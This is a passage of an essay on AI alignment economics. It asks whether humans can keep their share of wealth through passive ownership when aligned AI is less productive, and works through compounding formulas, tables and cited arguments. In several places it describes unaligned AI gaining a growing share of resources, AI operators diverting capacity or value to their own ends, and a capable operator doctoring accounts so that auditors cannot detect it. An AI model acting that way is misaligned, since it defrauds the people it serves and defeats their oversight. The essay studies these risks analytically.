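# Passive capital ownership as a way to earn market returns despite an alignment tax

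## How an alignment tax could shrink the human share of resources

Passive capital ownership means holding a broad spread of claims on businesses, usually through shares, bonds or index funds, without running those businesses or trying to pick the winners. A retired teacher whose pension fund tracks the stock market is a passive owner. Passive ownership might help with a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems serve the aims of the people who use them. Aligned AI may turn out to be less productive than unaligned AI. People who rely on aligned AI to invest their wealth would then fall behind rivals who don't accept that limit, some of which may be AI systems acting for themselves. Given enough time, those rivals could own nearly everything. But if a diversified owner earns the average return on all capital, whoever operates it, then it may not matter much that her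 own AI is less productive.

### Capital, returns and shares

Capital is anything durable that helps produce something else, such as a baker's oven, a truck or a data center. Its return is what it earns in a year, after costs, as a fraction of its value. If a $10,000 oven brings in $500 a year after the cost of flour, wages and repairs, its return is 5 percent. If the baker spends that $500 on more equipment, she starts the next year with 5 percent more capital. Reinvesting returns therefore makes an owner's capital grow.

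The need for labor has so far limited the importance of owning capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell compares capital to hammers and labor to the hands that swing them. Hammers lose value when there are too few hands, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful, so accumulating capital has tended to lower its return and raise wages. Trammell expects this to end when advanced robotics and AI can supply the hands too, making what people own matter far more than their ability to work.

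A group's resource share, s, is the fraction of the world's wealth that it holds. Here the group is humans together with the AI that serves them, so if they hold $99 of every $100, s is 0.99. Their share can fall even while their wealth rises. In a reply reproduced in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano concedes that AI probably makes humans richer in absolute terms, much as a rising China makes Americans richer. He still sees reason to worry about a falling share, because humans could come into conflict with a rival that has grown much stronger, and because they care about their fraction of influence over the future as well as their short-term wealth.

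Influence is more useful when it is flexible, meaning that its holder can decide later what to use the resources or power for. Money in a savings account, for example, is more flexible than a non-refundable concert ticket. Humans have good reason to want flexible influence because they have not yet settled what they want from the long-run future.

The alignment tax is the loss of output or growth from using AI that serves its users' aims instead of the most productive AI available. It is like the extra amount a builder charges because he follows the plans and lets the owner inspect the wiring. For example, OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead by the company's own account, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The size of the tax is in dispute. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning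 with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which models that gained more safety from training lost more general ability. However, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report a training method that removes the loss in reasoning for models of up to 671 billion parameters. It is also disputed whether alignment reduces growth or increases it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, derive conditions under which helping humans slows an AI lineage's reproduction at first but raises its growth in the long run.

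The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry credits Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax: getting people to pay it, through persuasion or coordination, and doing research to lower it. Passive ownership is a third approach, in which owners would avoid the tax, however high it stayed, by letting somebody else run their capital.

### Copying the rival's strategy

If aligned AI were as productive as other AI, there would be a fairly strong argument that a human majority could keep its position. The argument rests on the premise of *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy only means copying it.

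Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 percent. The humans can divide themselves into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and every group can use the same strategy as the unaligned AI. Each of the hundred players can then expect a hundredth of whatever is at stake, so the humans together can expect to keep their 99 percent share. They might do better by acting together, for instance to shut the unaligned AI down.

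This rests on a theorem by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's setting, each of n players picks an action and receives a share, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap payoffs. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above one, can secure at least (k−1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown features of the environment turn out to be. The 99 percent case is k = 100. In the proof, the majority splits into k−1 teams, each as large as the minority, and each team draws its actions independently from the same probability distribution that the minority uses. By symmetry, each team has the same expected share as the minority, so the minority's expected share is at most 1/k.

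This only guarantees keeping one's share. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that the guarantee can't be improved, because in some games a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players can get no more than half. Taylor raises the more practical difficulty that copying requires some knowledge of what the other side is doing, and that in the real world the right move depends on one's circumstances. A rival's plan to mine the hill next to its factory is no use to someone whose factory is by the sea. The majority has to copy a general method for turning its own circumstances into resources, and Taylor leaves open how anyone would extract such a method from another agent's behavior.

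An alignment tax violates the theorem's symmetry condition. Suppose an unaligned AI builds data centers, rents them out and reinvests the proceeds. Humans can see this strategy and copy it, but if their own AI runs data centers less productively, the unaligned AI might earn 10 percent a year while the humans earn 9. Swapping the two sides' actions would then no longer swap their payoffs, so the theorem does not apply.

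Wei Dai, a regular critic of Christiano's proposals, argued in the comments under Christiano's post that some of this tax may be inherent in making an AI obedient. Human users make mistakes, especially in long-term planning. A corrigible AI, which accepts correction and defers to what its user currently wants, will respect many of those mistakes, so it should do worse than an AI that optimizes a goal without deferring to anyone. Christiano answered that the instruction need not be as narrow as "start a car company". A user could ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep her in control of it, and let the AI judge which resources are worth having. If it worked, this would considerably reduce the disadvantage of deference, but it requires an AI that faithfully follows such a broad instruction, and building one is most of the alignment problem.

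### Efficiency and safety

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano proposes measuring the disadvantage by scoring an AI system on efficiency and safety. Efficiency is the cost of the cheapest system able to do the same task, divided by the system's own cost, so at 90 percent efficiency a user gets nine-tenths as much for her money. Safety is the expected fraction of the system's output that the user captures, with the rest going to ends she did not choose. In the simplest version, output is proportional to efficiency, and the user receives efficiency times safety.

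A fully safe system that is 70 percent efficient gives its user 0.7 units of output and puts nothing toward other ends. A fully efficient system that is 80 percent safe gives her 0.8 units and puts 0.2 toward other ends. A user who wants the most for herself picks the second system and so supports those other ends. Christiano lists this kind of self-interest among the reasons people might choose unsafe systems, along with sympathy for the system's values and payment from someone who has that sympathy.

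The essay presents the split as crude, and it is, but *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) has since built something similar into a full model of a market. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divide it between the owners' work and an unauthorized task. The safety fraction therefore depends on market conditions rather than being a fixed property of the machine. When agents divert more capacity, wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable at the margin. This leads the agents to return some of the diverted capacity to the owners' work, though a rising risk of a common loss can weaken the effect.

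Christiano focuses on the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, because resources in unsafe hands compound faster when the gap is large. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society can handle a gap of 10 percent. Researchers' preference for safe projects helps a little, and regulation would need to hinder unsafe projects only very slightly. A tenfold gap would be much harder to handle. Christiano estimates that in today's world, a tenfold boost in productivity would multiply its users' proportional influence by between 30 and 1,000 every decade. A tiny amount of unsafe investment would soon become a major force in the world, and preventing it would require very tight and nearly universal controls. Christiano doubts that countries could agree on such controls, and compares the task to nuclear disarmament. The resulting advice is to aim for safe systems that are 90 percent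 as efficient as unsafe ones, without worrying about the remaining 10 percent.

### How fast the share falls

The compounding is simple enough to work out exactly. Let rivals' capital grow at a rate g per year and human capital at g − τ, where τ (tau) is the growth that humans lose to the alignment tax. The ratio of human to rival wealth is s/(1−s), the odds in the bookmaker's sense: a 99 percent share means odds of 99 to 1. Human wealth after t years is its starting value times e^((g−τ)t), and rival wealth is its starting value times e^(gt). Divide one by the other and g cancels:

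s(t)/(1 − s(t)) = [s(0)/(1 − s(0))] × e^(−τt)

If the odds start at 99 to 1, they take ln(99)/τ years, or about 4.6/τ, to reach 1 to 1. That is about 460 years for a gap of one percentage point (τ = 0.01) and about 46 years for a gap of ten points.

| Human share, starting from 99% | Gap of 1 point a year | Gap of 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 240 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 460 years | 46 years |
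| 10% | 679 years | 68 years |
| 1% | 919 years | 92 years |

The human share falls slowly at first. With a one-point gap, humans still hold about 91 percent after 230 years, halfway to parity. Raising the initial odds tenfold delays parity by only 230 years at a one-point gap and 23 years at a ten-point gap. Because the share does not depend on g, fast growth does not protect it. If rivals grow at 5 percent and humans at 4, humans are about a hundred million times richer than at the start by the time their share falls to half. The 460-year extrapolation is not a literal forecast, but it shows that humans can grow much richer while their share shrinks.

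The formula also accounts for Christiano's range. If capital that is ten times as productive earns ten times the return, the gap is nine times the ordinary rate. At an ordinary rate of 3.8 percent, close to the growth of the world economy, the gap is 34 percentage points, and the ratio of rivals' capital to aligned capital grows 30-fold in a decade. At 7.7 percent, closer to the return on a good stock portfolio, the gap is 69 points and the ratio grows 1,000-fold. Rivals that start behind by 99 to 1 would then reach parity in 7 to 14 years. If aligned capital instead earns nine-tenths of what its rivals earn, and the rivals earn 7.7 percent, the gap is under 0.8 points and parity takes about 600 years.

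A modest tax gives humans a long time only if the economy keeps growing at roughly its present pace. The 600-year figure assumes today's returns. If AI pushed the return on capital up to 77 percent a year, the same 10 percent tax would reduce growth by almost 8 percentage points, and the 600 years would become 60. In both cases, parity arrives after the rivals' capital has doubled about 66 times.

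An alignment tax compounds only if it lowers growth year after year. If alignment work instead costs humans a fifth of their capital once, the odds drop from 99 to about 79 and the human share falls from 99 percent to 98.8 percent, where it stays. The same compounding appears in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), where several AIs each give part of their resources to humans and grow in proportion to what they keep. A single AI with low enough alignment is then enough to drive the human share down to or below a baseline level in finite time.

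When τ is zero, the odds do not change, which matches Christiano's remark in the 2014 essay *Machine intelligence and capital* that shares stay fixed if everyone reinvests everything. The calculation here also leaves out differences in spending. Its more important assumption is that each group operates the capital it owns. Human capital grows at g − τ because humans run it with their own, less productive AI, while rival capital grows at g because the rivals run it with theirs. The retired teacher does not operate what she owns. Her fund owns a small part of an airline, and she does not schedule its flights or choose the software that does. If the airline uses the most productive AI on the market and pays its shareholders what they are due, her savings grow at the airline's rate, whatever AI she has at home.

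## The argument that owners earn the market return whoever runs their capital

The argument for passive ownership extends the retired teacher's position to everyone. If humans own 99 percent of the world's capital and collect the average return on it, they should still own 99 percent a century later, even if unaligned AI runs every factory. Here, an owner holds the claim on what capital earns, and an operator decides day to day how to use it. The market return is the average return on all capital in the economy, weighted by value, before owners spend anything.

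Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), reports hearing a version of this fairly often, with humanity as a rentier class that contributes almost nothing to an AI economy and lives well off what it owns. Millidge rejects it. The closest thing to a full defense is *The Market Singularity*, an essay that compares humanity to a startup founder who must choose between control of a small company and a stake in a much bigger one. In full, the argument needs seven premises:

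1. One party can own capital while another operates it.
2. Operators compete for the capital that owners have to place.
3. Competition makes operators pass the return on to owners and keep only what their work costs.
4. Humans can buy a spread of claims that represents the whole economy, including its newest parts.
5. Humans reinvest as large a fraction of their returns as other owners do.
6. Courts, governments and operators honor the claims.
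7. A claim on wealth gives its holder influence.

On this argument, the human share of wealth, and of influence, stays constant. Suppose the market return is r and every owner reinvests a fraction k of it. In a year, human wealth H grows to H(1 + kr) and the world's wealth W grows to W(1 + kr). The growth factor cancels, so the human share H/W doesn't change, however large r is. The alignment tax lowered the human share earlier by creating a gap between two growth rates, but here all wealth grows at the same rate.

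### From owning to influence

People have long owned capital that others operate. In Millidge's account of feudalism, landowners left the farming to tenants and took nearly the whole surplus as rent. They could do this because everybody needed land, tenants competed for it, and both sides knew roughly what a field would yield. The arrangement weakened when factories came, partly because a landowner had little idea what a factory on a given site could earn.

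If humans began with 99 percent of the capital, AI operators would have a strong reason to compete to manage it, since AIs would own only $1 in every $100. Suppose several operators can each earn $20 a year on $100 of capital, after paying for everything but their own work. One offers the owner $15 and keeps $5. Another would rather keep $3 than nothing, so it offers $17. The bidding stops when operators keep just enough to cover their own electricity and hardware. *The Market Singularity* predicts that competition will push operators' earnings closer to their costs among AIs than among human managers, because anyone who sees operators earning more than their costs can start up more copies.

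Robin Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, takes a similar view. Its machine workers are computer models of particular human brains. Because they are cheap to copy, their wages fall to the price of a tiny body, a few watts of energy and a network connection. The wealth of people who own real estate, or businesses that build, maintain or supply the machines, grows about as fast as the economy. In Hanson's account, this does not depend much on whether the machines are legal slaves, free minds who rent their bodies, or free minds deep in debt. That helps the argument for passive ownership, because humans would not have to own the workers if they owned what the workers need.

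Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a paper about how humans might slowly lose their place in the economy, culture and the state, adds that AIs can't build up capital if they spend their whole wage on the computing power they run on. A commenter objected that the same reasoning would show that companies can never grow, since competition is supposed to bring their revenue down to their expenses. Yet some companies do earn more than they spend, and turn the difference into a lasting advantage. Davidson granted that AI wages probably won't fall all the way to the cost of computing power, but expected them to come close. The argument holds only if leakage, the part of the return on human-owned capital that operators keep and reinvest for themselves, is near zero.

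Buying a representative spread of claims takes little skill in a well-functioning market. *The Market Singularity* points out that simple rules may be enough to diversify, and that where well-informed traders can bet against an overpriced share, they correct the price for uninformed buyers too. Even passive investors must trade regularly, as Pedersen (2018) argues in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, because companies issue and buy back shares and indexes change their membership. Buying into new firms is harder. On Millidge's reading of history, landed aristocrats might have saved their position by selling their estates and investing in industry, but most of the growth went to new firms, which are hard for any outsider to buy broadly.

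The premise about reinvestment closely resembles an argument in Trammell's work on inequality among humans. If everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same interest, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell expects the wealthiest to save at higher rates and earn higher interest. The same reasoning applies to AIs, so AI owners who saved more than human owners would grow their wealth faster.

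In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, and calls this basic math. But Mowshowitz objects to the unstated premises that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they invest sensibly while AI far outmatches them, and that property rights last indefinitely at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. Mowshowitz also holds that if the law lets AIs own capital, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to the AIs whose job is to get them.

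That last claim does not follow if the seven premises hold. An AI that owns an index fund earns exactly the same return as the teacher earns on hers. To pull ahead, it must find investments that her fund can't buy, spend less than she does, keep part of what it manages for her, or get the rules changed. Each of these would make one of the premises false. Mowshowitz rejects several of the premises, so the two sides disagree about whether the premises are true but agree on the logic.

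*The Market Singularity* imagines humans buying political influence. They would stop trying to hold on to decision-making offices and instead hire lobbyists to secure whatever regulations they need to live, with a fortune so large that the cost hardly matters. This makes the strong assumption that political power can be bought like any other good. Even this essay stops short of the full conclusion, since it expects AIs to keep some of what they earn, accepts that their share of power will only rise, and hopes that competition and efficient markets will slow the rise.

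### Who pays the alignment tax

Suppose unaligned operators earn 20 percent a year on capital and aligned operators earn 18 percent. On $100, an aligned operator can offer its owner at most $18, so an owner who insists on one for the sake of her principles or her safety gives up $2 a year. Passive owners avoid this alignment tax and earn the full $20 because they don't require their operators to be aligned.

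An owner who insists on aligned AI bears the tax even if she sells her company. If she writes a permanent rule into its charter that only aligned AI may run it, the company pays out $18 a year instead of $20. Buyers who can earn 20 percent elsewhere will pay her $90 for it, since $18 is 20 percent of $90. She loses $10 when she adopts the rule, and every later buyer earns the same 20 percent as everyone else. An index fund can therefore own some companies run by aligned AI without paying the tax, as long as it buys them at a price that already reflects their lower profits.

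Suppose humans start with $99 and their rivals with $1, returns arrive once a year, and everyone reinvests everything. If humans operate their own capital with aligned AI, they earn 18 percent while their rivals earn 20 percent, so the ratio of their wealth to their rivals' is multiplied by 1.18/1.20, or about 0.983, every year. If they own passively and none of their return leaks away, both sides earn 20 percent and the ratio stays at 99 to 1. Humans could also divide their money equally between the two approaches each year and earn 19 percent.

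| Human share after | All run by aligned AI (18%) | Half and half (19%) | All passive, no leakage (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 97.7% | 98.5% | 99% |
| 100 years | 94.9% | 97.7% | 99% |
| 200 years | 77.4% | 94.9% | 99% |

Over the first 50 years, the tax barely changes the human share, but it has a much bigger effect on wealth. By year 50, humans who operate their own capital have about $389,000, less than half the $901,000 they would have had as passive owners. Their share remains high because they started so far ahead of their rivals, who have only $9,100. An owner who cares about her own standard of living therefore has a reason to switch to passive ownership long before anyone worried about the human share would notice a problem.

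The last column depends heavily on the assumption of no leakage. Unlike money lost to the alignment tax, which goes to nobody, leaked money goes to the rivals. So while humans own nearly everything, a point of leakage reduces their share far more than a point of tax does.

Owners who avoid the tax also have to rely on AI that is not aligned with their interests. Davidson says this explicitly in a scenario that makes the best case for a view the notes as a whole doubt. In the scenario, most people come to think it fine for AI to spend a growing part of the economy on its own ends. A shrinking minority of sensible people invest in the stock market and keep some control, but they reluctantly use misaligned AI to hold on to their share. Passive ownership could work perfectly for them while the total human share fell, because everyone else was giving theirs away.

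The same scenario ends with AI that diverts more than 99 percent of the value from its users, at which point using misaligned AI no longer preserves anybody's share. In Christiano's Arbital essay, an operator's safety is measured by how much value it hands over, and capital run by unsafe AI counts against the human population. Under the argument for passive ownership, the same capital counts as human, on the grounds that competition between operators can push the fraction of value that owners receive close to one even if engineers can't. But Christiano's definition of a safe system also requires the user to keep effective control over most of the resources it acquires, and receiving dividends doesn't establish that control.

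### Christiano's model of static shares

In a 2014 essay on machine intelligence and capital, Christiano asks why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had so little predictable effect on the world today. He starts from a model he calls naive and empirically untenable, in which the world uses this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever controls the resources now controls what they produce. Strictly, the model is about values, and it includes people only as bundles of values. A value controls a resource when the resource is used to serve it, and the value can be anything from utilitarianism to one politician's self-interest.

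Owners whose values make them patient reinvest everything, so their share of resources grows as others spend, until they hold nearly everything and the shares stop changing. A patient owner who received 1 percent of the world's resources today would own about 1 percent for a very long time.

Real fortunes don't behave like this, and Christiano traces most of the reasons to one fact. The most important resources in the world are people, and nobody who controls wealth today can really control the people of tomorrow. Machine intelligence could change that once it is cheap enough to push human wages below the cost of living, because the resources that matter would then be things that somebody can own. The essay gives four reasons why the model fails today and answers each of them:

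| Why shares drift today | What machine intelligence might change |
|---|---|
| Each generation shapes the values of the next only loosely. If 1 percent of people share a person's values now, a different fraction may share them later. | Owners, or earlier machines, can probably set the values of new machines directly. |
| Most income is wages, so an owner of 1 percent of the capital collects only about 0.3 percent of world output. | The same owner has about 1 percent of the machines, and so collects about 1 percent of the income from labor too. |
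| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes and spread them around. | Machines may win political representation. If 1 percent of them share the owner's values, politics has no particular reason to make those values rarer. |
| Owners die, and the managers who take over have slightly different values. | An owner can design a manager with exactly her values, and it or its copies can serve indefinitely. |

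Christiano also considers the objection that owners never capture everything they create, so chance may scatter their wealth whatever they do. If the lost value disappears, everyone grows a little more slowly and their shares stay the same. If other people capture it, then being in a position to capture it is valuable, and a shrewd investor will own a proportional share of that too, so someone with 1 percent of the world's resources would collect 1 percent of these windfalls.

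The essay describes it as plausible, though far from certain, that the arrival of machine intelligence would freeze the distribution of influence in this way. It also warns that influence could shift a great deal during the transition, perhaps largely to machines with alien values. Fixed shares would benefit humans only if humans still hold a large share when the freeze begins.

The model supports passive ownership less than it first appears to. Three of the four changes, those involving values, politics and managers, help an owner whose machines share her values, and under an alignment tax those machines earn 18 percent. Only the point about income also applies to an owner whose capital is run by unaligned AI, since she is still entitled to what her machines earn. A fund with written rules could stand in for the like-minded manager. Politics is worse for her than in Christiano's version,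 because unaligned operators, if they gained the vote, could outvote the owners on how heavily to tax owners. The reply about luck is also weaker, because it works when investors can buy the lucky finder, and they can't buy shares in an AI that keeps part of the return for its own purposes.

### Operating, holding and picking

People who say that humans can keep up by investing may mean any of three strategies. The first is operating capital with aligned AI, which incurs the alignment tax on everything the AI does. The second is passive ownership. The third is active investing, where an aligned AI adviser chooses which companies to buy but unaligned operators still run them.

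The comments under Davidson's notes show how easily passive and active investing are confused. One critic took the claim to be that everyone would own index funds, and objected that an economy is hard to index in the middle of a technological upheaval. Davidson replied that he had a broader idea in mind, in which people would have AIs invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now. He said this would fail only if the AIs were quite badly misaligned.

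An adviser can do some things an index fund can't, such as find young companies that no index includes yet. But the alignment tax also applies to picking companies. Before costs, all investors together earn the market return, so whatever one group loses by choosing badly, another gains. Humans hold 99 percent of the market, so if their advisers are slightly worse than their rivals' and cost them just 0.1 percentage points a year, the rivals, who hold 1 percent, beat the market by 9.9 points. In the 20 percent economy, humans would earn 19.9 percent and their rivals 29.9. A passive owner mostly avoids this risk because she rarely trades on an opinion about which company is worth more.

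### What aligned AI still does for a passive owner

A passive owner still has work that she would want to give to an AI on her side. The AI would have to keep her claims safe, which is called custody, and prevent anyone from selling them without her permission. It would also have to vote her shares at company meetings and check that the accounts match the money coming in.

The alignment tax on custody, voting and checking may be smaller because these tasks are a small part of the economy. Suppose they cost an owner 0.1 percent of her wealth a year with the most productive AI, and three times as much with aligned AI. That is a larger proportional penalty than in running companies, where aligned AI earns nine-tenths as much, but it costs the owner only an extra 0.2 percent of her wealth a year. Humans who start with 99 percent of wealth and pay this would still have about 98.6 percent after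 200 years, compared with 77.4 percent if they ran everything themselves. Speed also matters less in these tasks. An owner whose custodian takes an hour to confirm a transfer is inconvenienced, but she does not lose her market to a faster competitor.

Aligned operators can help her even if she never hires one. Suppose there are so few unaligned operators that they can agree not to compete for her capital. They would still have to offer her at least $18 on her $100, because she could earn that with an aligned operator. This floor rises as aligned AI improves. It protects her income better than her share of total wealth, which would shrink if the operators paid her $18 and kept $2.

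The floor doesn't help an owner who can't tell what an operator is paying her, and auditing is the job where a low alignment tax is hardest to count on. An auditor has to follow what the operator did with the money, and if the operator is much more capable than any aligned auditor, honest books and doctored ones may look the same. An owner can make auditing easier by asking for cash dividends, which are simpler to verify than reported profits. She then knows how much the operator has paid her, but she still needs a way to find out how much it earned.

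## Why competitive markets tend to equalize returns across owners

The retired teacher's plan depends on her savings earning about as much as anyone else's, though she doesn't run the companies she owns and knows little about them. There is good reason to expect this in a competitive market, because owners move capital to wherever it earns the most, and each move narrows the difference in returns that prompted it.

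Suppose shipping and data centers each use $100 billion of capital, and one more dollar would earn 6 percent a year in shipping and 14 percent in data centers. These figures are the marginal product of capital, meaning what an extra unit of it adds to output. Shipowners stop replacing their oldest ships and build data centers with the money. The remaining ships serve the busiest routes, so the return on the next dollar in shipping rises. The new data centers get worse sites and customers willing to pay less, so the return there falls. If every $10 billion that moves raises the return in shipping by one percentage point and lowers the return in data centers by one, both reach 10 percent after $40 billion has moved, and nobody gains by moving more. Trammell notes that the interest rate, which is what an owner can earn per unit of capital, should then roughly equal this marginal product.

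Competition equalizes returns only after adjusting for risk. Investors may want a 13 percent return from a data center that might be obsolete in three years but accept 10 percent from a ship, and that gap can last indefinitely. A passive owner holds both, so she bears the average risk and earns the average reward for it.

As equipment wears out, owners can shift their capital by choosing where new investment goes, so ships don't have to be converted into data centers. Trammell considers an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If she reinvests all her returns in the other country, she will have twice as much there as in the first after around a decade at an interest rate of 5 percent, or after a year at 100 percent. Very fast growth should therefore help returns equalize sooner.

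Returns equalize only if there is free entry, so that anyone can build a data center, and mobile capital, so that owners can take their money out of shipping. There must also be many operators, because a single one could keep the higher return for itself. Finally, returns must not increase with scale. If each extra dollar invested in data centers earned more than the last, money would keep moving into them and the two returns would never equalize.

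Returns that stay constant as more capital is invested, which Trammell expects once machines can replace labor, are less of a problem. Data centers in the example would earn 14 percent on any amount of capital. Shipping would shrink until the last few ships also earned 14 percent, so owners would still get equal returns.

### A better company at a higher price

Investors can earn the same return on their next dollar in every company even when some companies are far more productive than others. Suppose two companies each own $100 of equipment that never wears out, and each earns $10 a year and pays it all to shareholders. Investors can get 10 percent elsewhere, so each company is worth $100. One company then announces that it has hired a much better AI operator, which charges only its costs, and that profits will be $20 a year from now on. Investors bid up its shares until the company is worth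 $200, at which price $20 a year is again a 10 percent return.

| | Company with the old operator | Company with the better operator |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $100 | $100 |
| Yearly profit | $10 | $20 |
| Profit as a fraction of equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Price of the whole company after the news | $100 | $200 |
| Yearly return to someone who buys after the news | 10% | 10% |

Those who owned the company before the news make a one-time gain, doubling their money. Anyone who buys afterwards earns 10 percent, the same as a buyer of the worse company. In the reverse case, the company whose charter allowed only aligned AI, the founder took the whole loss and later buyers earned the normal return.

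Investors pay for expected growth in the same way. Suppose they expect the better company to invest $50 of new money next year in a project that earns 20 percent forever. The project will be worth $100, so it adds $50 of value next year and about $45 to the share price today. If a company could reinvest half or more of its profits at 20 percent forever, its profits would grow by at least 10 percent a year, and no finite price would bring its return down to 10 percent. But investors would then stop lending or investing elsewhere at 10 percent, so the market return would rise above 10 percent.

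The large gains therefore go to people who own a company before other investors learn how good it is. Doing this by picking companies takes rare foresight. An investor who owns part of every company on the market does it automatically, if the company was for sale before then. She also owns any companies that it drives out of business.

### One percent of everything

Suppose an economy has n assets, worth V₁, V₂ and so on up to Vₙ, and their total value is W. Someone who owns a fraction x of every asset has wealth of

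xV₁ + xV₂ + … + xVₙ = x(V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) = xW

However the asset values change, she still owns the fraction x of each asset, so she owns x of the new total. If 999 of a thousand companies go bankrupt and the last becomes the whole economy, an owner of 1 percent of each company ends up with 1 percent of the economy. She also receives x of every dividend.

This proof doesn't assume competition, equal returns or even sensible prices, so someone who owns a slice of everything doesn't need returns to equalize. Equalization matters to owners who hold only some assets, such as a teacher whose fund covers only large companies in her own country. She needs the assets she owns to earn about the same return as the ones she doesn't.

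In *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, the economist William Sharpe (1991) used the same arithmetic to criticize the fund management industry. He defined a passive investor as someone who holds every security in a market in proportion to its value, and an active investor as anyone else. Before costs, the two groups together earn the market return. Passive investors each earn that return, so active investors must also earn it on average, and one can beat the market only if another falls short. Active investors spend more on research and trading, so after costs the average actively managed dollar earns less than the average passively managed dollar.

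If humans own 99 percent of every asset and never trade, the AIs that own the other 1 percent can only beat each other, however clever they are. Humans lose this protection if they hire slightly worse stock-pickers than their rivals do, because they are then trading against those rivals.

Passive owners still have to pay someone to run the fund, but the cost is small. *The Value of Information* (2026) extends a calculation by the economist Kenneth French and finds that the total cost of passive investing in US shares fell from 0.18 percent a year in 1980 to 0.055 percent in 2024. If humans paid the 2024 rate, their rivals paid nothing and the money disappeared, humans who started with 99 times their rivals' wealth would stay ahead for more than 8,000 years.

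### Trades that passive owners can't avoid

Sharpe's proof covers a fixed set of securities over one period. In footnotes, he sets new listings aside and concedes that passive managers who buy or sell may have to pay active managers for trading with them. Pedersen shows how much these exceptions matter over longer periods. Someone who bought the entire US stock market in 1926, and then neither bought new shares nor reinvested dividends, would have owned only about 60 percent of it ten years later and just under 10 percent by the time Pedersen was writing.

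A passive owner has to keep buying to hold the same fraction of the market. Pedersen calculates that changes in the US stock market between 1926 and 2015 averaged 7.6 percent of its value a year. New listings, further share sales, delistings and buybacks made up 5.3 percentage points of that, and most of the rest was events such as mergers, which may not require a trade. Bond owners have to trade more, about 20 percent a year, because bonds mature and borrowers issue new ones.

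A passive investor is not guaranteed the same price as everyone else when she trades. When American companies first sell shares to the public, the offer price is on average 10 to 20 percent below the price at which the shares then trade. New listings add about 1.2 percent to the market each year. Multiplying this by a 15 percent discount, Pedersen estimates that an informed investor who buys in these offerings earns about 0.18 percentage points a year more than a passive investor who buys afterwards. Part of that gain comes from the companies' original owners, who sold too cheaply, so it overstates the passive investor's loss.

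A passive investor could ask for a fixed fraction of every share offering. But when the offer price is too low, informed investors also ask for shares, so she gets only part of her order and has to buy the rest at the higher market price. When the offer price is too high, informed investors stay away and she gets everything she asked for. Being left with the worse trades because others know more is called adverse selection.

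Companies can do something similar with their own shares by issuing them when prices are high and buying them back when prices are low. Swedroe's *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication* quotes research on this by the economists Marco Sammon and John Shim. Index funds mechanically adjust their holdings in response, so they buy when prices are high and sell when prices are low.

How much humans lose by overpaying for new shares depends on who gets the proceeds. Suppose a company is really worth $100, but its 100 shares trade at $1.10 each, and humans own 99 of them. The company sells ten new shares at $1.10, and humans buy 9.9 of them, in proportion to their 99% stake. The $11 raised makes the company worth $111, or about $1.01 a share. Humans lose 90 cents on the new shares, but their old shares gain 90 cents because the overpayment went to a company they own. If humans can always buy their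 exact proportion of new shares at the issue price, they lose nothing, whatever that price is.

The protection disappears when somebody else gets the money, as when a founder sells part of a company that humans have never owned, or when employees sell shares they received as pay. The second case seems to be common. Sammon and Shim (2024), in *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?*, find that when index funds are net buyers, the main sellers are companies themselves, which provide almost one new share for every share the funds buy. Their evidence suggests that most of these shares start out as pay.

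Index funds also make some trades that other traders can predict. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, a list of about 500 large American companies, has to buy a company's shares when the company joins the list. *On the hidden costs of passive investing* (Tasitsiomi, 2025) models a trader who buys the shares first and sells them to the fund on the day the company joins. In the model, a fund that waits until that day pays several percent more than one that gradually buys a small part of the shares in advance.

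Prices suggest that competition has removed most of this cost. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) reports that joining the S&P 500 raised a company's share price by an average of 7.4 percent relative to the market in the 1990s, but by less than 1 percent between 2010 and 2020, even though index funds had become much larger. This is partly because many of the companies now move up from an index of mid-sized firms, so one set of funds sells as another buys. The paper also suggests, more tentatively, that traders have become better at having shares ready for the funds. When many traders know that a fund must buy, they compete to sell to it. These findings are reassuring about predictable trades, but less so about trades where one side knows something important that the other doesn't.

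### When the other traders are better-informed AIs

A commenter on Trammell's essay argues that information asymmetries will favor AIs and prevent efficient indexing. An AI may know that a factory will close next week, but it can't use that knowledge to take money from the teacher on assets she already owns unless she trades. Her yearly loss, as a share of her wealth, is the fraction she trades multiplied by her loss per dollar traded, so trading half as much on the same terms halves the loss.

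The table applies this to humans who start with 99 percent of all wealth. It assumes that all their trading losses go to rivals and that the two groups otherwise earn and reinvest at the same rates. The human share after 100 years is then 99 percent times e^(−100ℓ), where ℓ is the yearly loss as a fraction of human wealth.

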